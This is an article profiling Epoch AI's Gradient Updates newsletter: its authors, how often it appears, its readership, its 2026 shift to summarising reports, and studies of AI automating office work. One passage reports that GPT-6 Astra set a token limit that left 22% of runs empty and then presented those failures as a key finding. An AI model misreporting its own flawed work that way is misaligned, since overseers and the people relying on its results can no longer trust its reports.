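Ho expected to keep his job for a handful of years after AI could do large parts of it, so he didn't conclude that he would be out of work by 2029. When AI takes over one task, people shift to whatever it still does badly, and it's hard to predict what that will be. He acknowledged that more skilled users might get better results, and invited people in other professions to repeat the exercise.

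Epoch itself took up the idea in a much larger study, which Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham published on 8 October 2026 as the first of the Epoch Automation Reports. As Mike Mantell and Elliot Stewart explained in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against Epoch's standards, according to the institute's profile page, *Kelly Hong*.

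In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that work by the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria, and that only 100% would justify handing over a task. The remaining criteria may be the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean automation is two-thirds complete. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who did that would have misunderstood the experiment, even if the rest of the report was tidy.

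The researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the test useful, but it also lowers the average score, so a flat score in future editions wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had stopped.

On 17 November Epoch published an update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work* (Hong, 2026). It reported that neither of these newer models nor four others met the employee standard, although the two led the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fits Ho's low odds for 2026 but doesn't settle his forecasts, because the tasks and rules differ. For instance, Ho gave two rounds of comments on the article, while the later models got none.

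Epoch also applies its own standards, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would reject. The Remote Labor Index, an outside comparison, tests AI on real freelance projects, which human evaluators judge as a paying client would. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. That rate is far below 65% because a project counts only if all of it is good enough. The result is consistent with Epoch's finding that AI still fails most complete jobs, though the completion rate has risen quickly.

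### Common structure, unequal evidence

All three issues start from a common belief and look for a doubtful assumption behind it. For the old energy figure, that assumption was a 2,000-token answer. Erdil and Barnett questioned whether research is mostly reasoning, and Ho questioned whether benchmark tasks resemble a job. Each issue then replaces the assumption and reaches a conclusion specific enough for others to dispute.

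The energy estimate is the best supported, because its question was narrow and companies with real data later published similar numbers. Ho watched AI fail at actual work, which is more direct evidence than any economic model, but he picked the three tasks himself and was the only judge. The Automation Reports use written criteria and more tasks, and Epoch can repeat them as new models appear.

Erdil and Barnett's thesis has the widest implications but the least direct support. Their historical productivity figures are solid, but extrapolating from them to an economy full of AI workers depends on a substitution rate that nobody has measured for AI research. Barnett's restatement also compares two hypothetical economies, so it is hard to disprove with ordinary growth statistics. Their prediction about the order of events is easier to test. It would be wrong if AI took over AI research while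 most office workers still had their jobs.

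## Who writes it, how often does it appear, and what changed in 2026?

Erdil and Barnett soon went to work on automation full time. On 17 April 2025, they and Tamay Besiroglu announced their company, Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn office jobs by trial and error, and noted that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Their business plan was close to the thesis of Erdil and Barnett's issue on broad automation. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch. Erdil and Besiroglu planned to stay for another month or so, so Erdil probably left around mid-May, about five months after launching the newsletter.

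### From one main writer to many

Nobody replaced Erdil as the main writer. In December 2025, Epoch AI listed its ten most popular short pieces of the year, and five were issues of Gradient Updates. Josh You wrote two of them, the ChatGPT energy estimate and an essay on how far reasoning models could scale. Developers had said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reasoning training at the current rate for only a year or two before they ran short of compute. Anson Ho and a co-author wrote another, on how large a US government AI project could get with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They concluded that it could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

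By the summer of 2026, Gradient Updates had many authors. Epoch AI's website lists thirteen across the ten issues from 25 May to 27 August. Ten of them appear only once, but some of those, such as Josh You, had written more in the past, so a count over one summer understates their contribution.

| Author | Issues signed, 25 May to 27 August 2026 | Subjects, including earlier issues |
|---|---|---|
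| Anson Ho | 5 | Automation of office work and research, the economy after AGI, Chinese AI companies, hacking by AI |
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | 4 | Automation of AI research, Chinese AI companies, hacking by AI, long-range forecasts |
| Alexander Barry | 2 | Hacking by AI |
| Josh You | 1 | Energy use, the scaling of reasoning models, AI companies' revenue |
| Greg Burnham | 1 | Benchmarks |
| Jaime Sevilla | 1 | Compute |

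Several of these authors run the part of Epoch that they write about. Burnham is head of benchmarks, and Barry is head of capabilities tracking. Denain leads the Insights Team, according to the podcast episode *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). The episode also covered Chinese job postings as evidence about the country's AI labs. Denain had written an issue on that subject in June with Ho and Cheryl Wu, based on 1,604 postings.

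Most essays now have more than one author. Seven of the ten summer issues did, and one, on whether people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, had four. Ho co-wrote five issues in a row between 9 June and 7 July. Campbell Hutcheson wrote one of the three solo essays, using Anthropic's expansion as a case study to argue that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

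Epoch says it also runs guest posts, but its list gives names without affiliations, so readers can't always tell who is a guest. The clearest outside contributors are Google DeepMind's policy team, which contributed to a 2025 issue, and the economist Philip Trammell, who wrote an issue with Ho.

### Is it weekly?

Erdil promised a weekly newsletter, and Epoch's website still called it weekly in December 2026, but it came out less often than that in 2025. Epoch AI counted 37 issues for the year in its December 2025 review and 40 in the impact report it published three weeks later, and did not explain the difference. Either count works out to one issue every nine or ten days, roughly three-quarters of a weekly schedule.

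In its impact report, Epoch described a "weekly cadence" for short material in two formats, Data Insights and Gradient Updates. That is accurate for the two combined, since the 38 Data Insights and 40 Gradient Updates issues amount to about three pieces every two weeks. But the report's plans for 2026 also include "our weekly Gradient Updates newsletter", and the newsletter hasn't been weekly in 2026.

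The ten issues on the website from the summer of 2026 came out ten days apart on average, with gaps ranging from two days to three weeks. June had four issues, close to the weekly target, and July had two. The website's list omits the August essay on Nvidia, and including it would lower the average gap to a little over nine days.

Missing the target probably matters little to readers, since Erdil never meant the essays to follow the week's news. But good timing can help an issue. In early 2025, the newsletter explained how DeepSeek had trained a leading open model with a tenth of the compute of its nearest rival, Llama 3. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1 and became famous, and the essay became one of the year's most popular.

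### How many people read it?

Epoch has published several measures of its audience, but none of them covers Gradient Updates alone.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 10,300 subscribers | Epoch's newsletter subscribers as of January 2026, not divided by newsletter |
| Nearly 500,000 page views | All Data Insights and Gradient Updates on Epoch's website, as of December 2025 |
| Nearly 5,000 hours of engagement | The same pages |
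| Over 6 million impressions | Twitter posts about both formats |
| 987,000 active users | Epoch's whole website in 2025 |

The subscriber count of 10,300 was 2.8 times the previous year's, and no newer total seems to be public. Since September 2025, people who subscribe to Epoch on Substack have received everything by default, so many of them may have signed up for the data and never open the essays. The figure of 987,000 website users is an even less reliable measure of the newsletter's readership, because the site's most visited page was its tracker of benchmark results.

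The page views are the most useful of these numbers. Half a million views spread over the 73 short pieces that Epoch counted for 2025 is nearly 7,000 each, though the popular ones must have had many more. Five thousand hours divided by half a million views is about 36 seconds per view. That is long enough to take in a Data Insight's graph but not to read a 3,000-word essay, so many visitors evidently looked at a chart or a headline number and left. The figures exclude people who read the essays by email or on Substack, who may well be the more careful readers.

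Epoch ranked its short pieces by website views, partly for convenience. It noted that social media impressions might have been a better measure, since it sees more engagement there.

### The move to summaries of reports

In September 2026, Gradient Updates began publishing short versions of Epoch's longer reports. After a four-week pause, at least six issues came out on Substack between 24 September and 12 November, all labelled "Gradient Updates". Each opens with a note that it is a summary or condensed version of a longer report on Epoch's website. Lynette Bye co-wrote all six with one or two researchers. On 4 December, the latest issue listed on Epoch's website was still Bye and Josh You's essay on AI companies' revenue, from 27 August, so someone who followed only the website could easily think the newsletter had ended that month.

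Two of the six return to the subject of the first issue, China's access to computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) examined the plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them, so it has roughly 25 times less total compute to sell. They expected Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

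In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a single site to identify the cooling units on the roofs. They calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in the three buildings already running. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch's 7% figure is the central estimate divided by the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. This issue is a condensed version, but it includes the method, the interval and a link to the full calculations, so readers can check a good deal without opening the report.

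In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the coming hardware could run. Production of AI chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so they used projected memory shipments to work out how many chips manufacturers could make. They concluded that two years' worth of new chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Slow data centre construction could delay this, and the agents would also need useful work to do, a condition included in the issue's full title.

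The remaining three cover the falling price of AI, the attempt to have AI rediscover a research result, and the first of the Epoch Automation Reports. The issue on prices shows how the new format can go wrong. The underlying report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The issue, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares this to a $50,000 car that sells for $296 two years later. But it says near the top that the trend covers the past five years, and a few paragraphs later that the measurements cover three. Three years fits the report's starting date, so the five looks like a slip, and the report is the safer source to cite for the finding.

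Regular followers of Epoch may also have seen the findings before the issue arrives. Epoch published the first Automation Report 18 days before the Gradient Updates summary. Its digest email covered the Huawei report on 12 September, 12 days before Gradient Updates did. On 23 September, five days before the summary of the price report came out, Tabarrok (2026) called the report "amazing" and linked directly to it in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, a post on a popular economics blog.

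Not every report seems to get a summary. The Epoch Brief of 8 October also linked to work on how Chinese AI developers make money and on China's exposure to chip supply chain disruptions, but none of the six summaries is about either.

Epoch doesn't seem to have publicly explained the change or Bye's role. The report on AI prices doesn't credit Bye in its page data, but its summary does, which suggests that Bye contributes to the shorter versions. A job board listed a vacancy for a writer and editor at Epoch in September 2026, but there is no evidence that Bye filled it. The change fits one of Epoch's stated aims for 2026, to make its research more accessible, but fits less well with the same plan's aim of supporting discussion through "commentary" in Gradient Updates. The change may also explain why the website's list stopped, since the full reports are already on the site and the summaries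 are less necessary there.

The new format makes it harder to tell the authors' views from Epoch's, because the newsletter's views disclaimer doesn't cover the reports it now summarises. This probably causes little trouble in practice, because the summaries mostly present measurements. The loss of opinion essays matters more. Neither Ho nor Denain wrote any of the six autumn issues, though between them they had written half of the summer's. Denain was still debating forecasts publicly in September, but on Lambert's podcast.

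There is no clear sign that readers mind. At one point in October, Epoch AI's Substack page showed 47 to 62 likes for each of the three August issues in the website's list and 26 to 47 for each of the first four summaries, but the August issues had had more time to collect likes. The summary by Owen and Bye, on whether AI can automate AI research, later reached 65, more than any August issue had in October.
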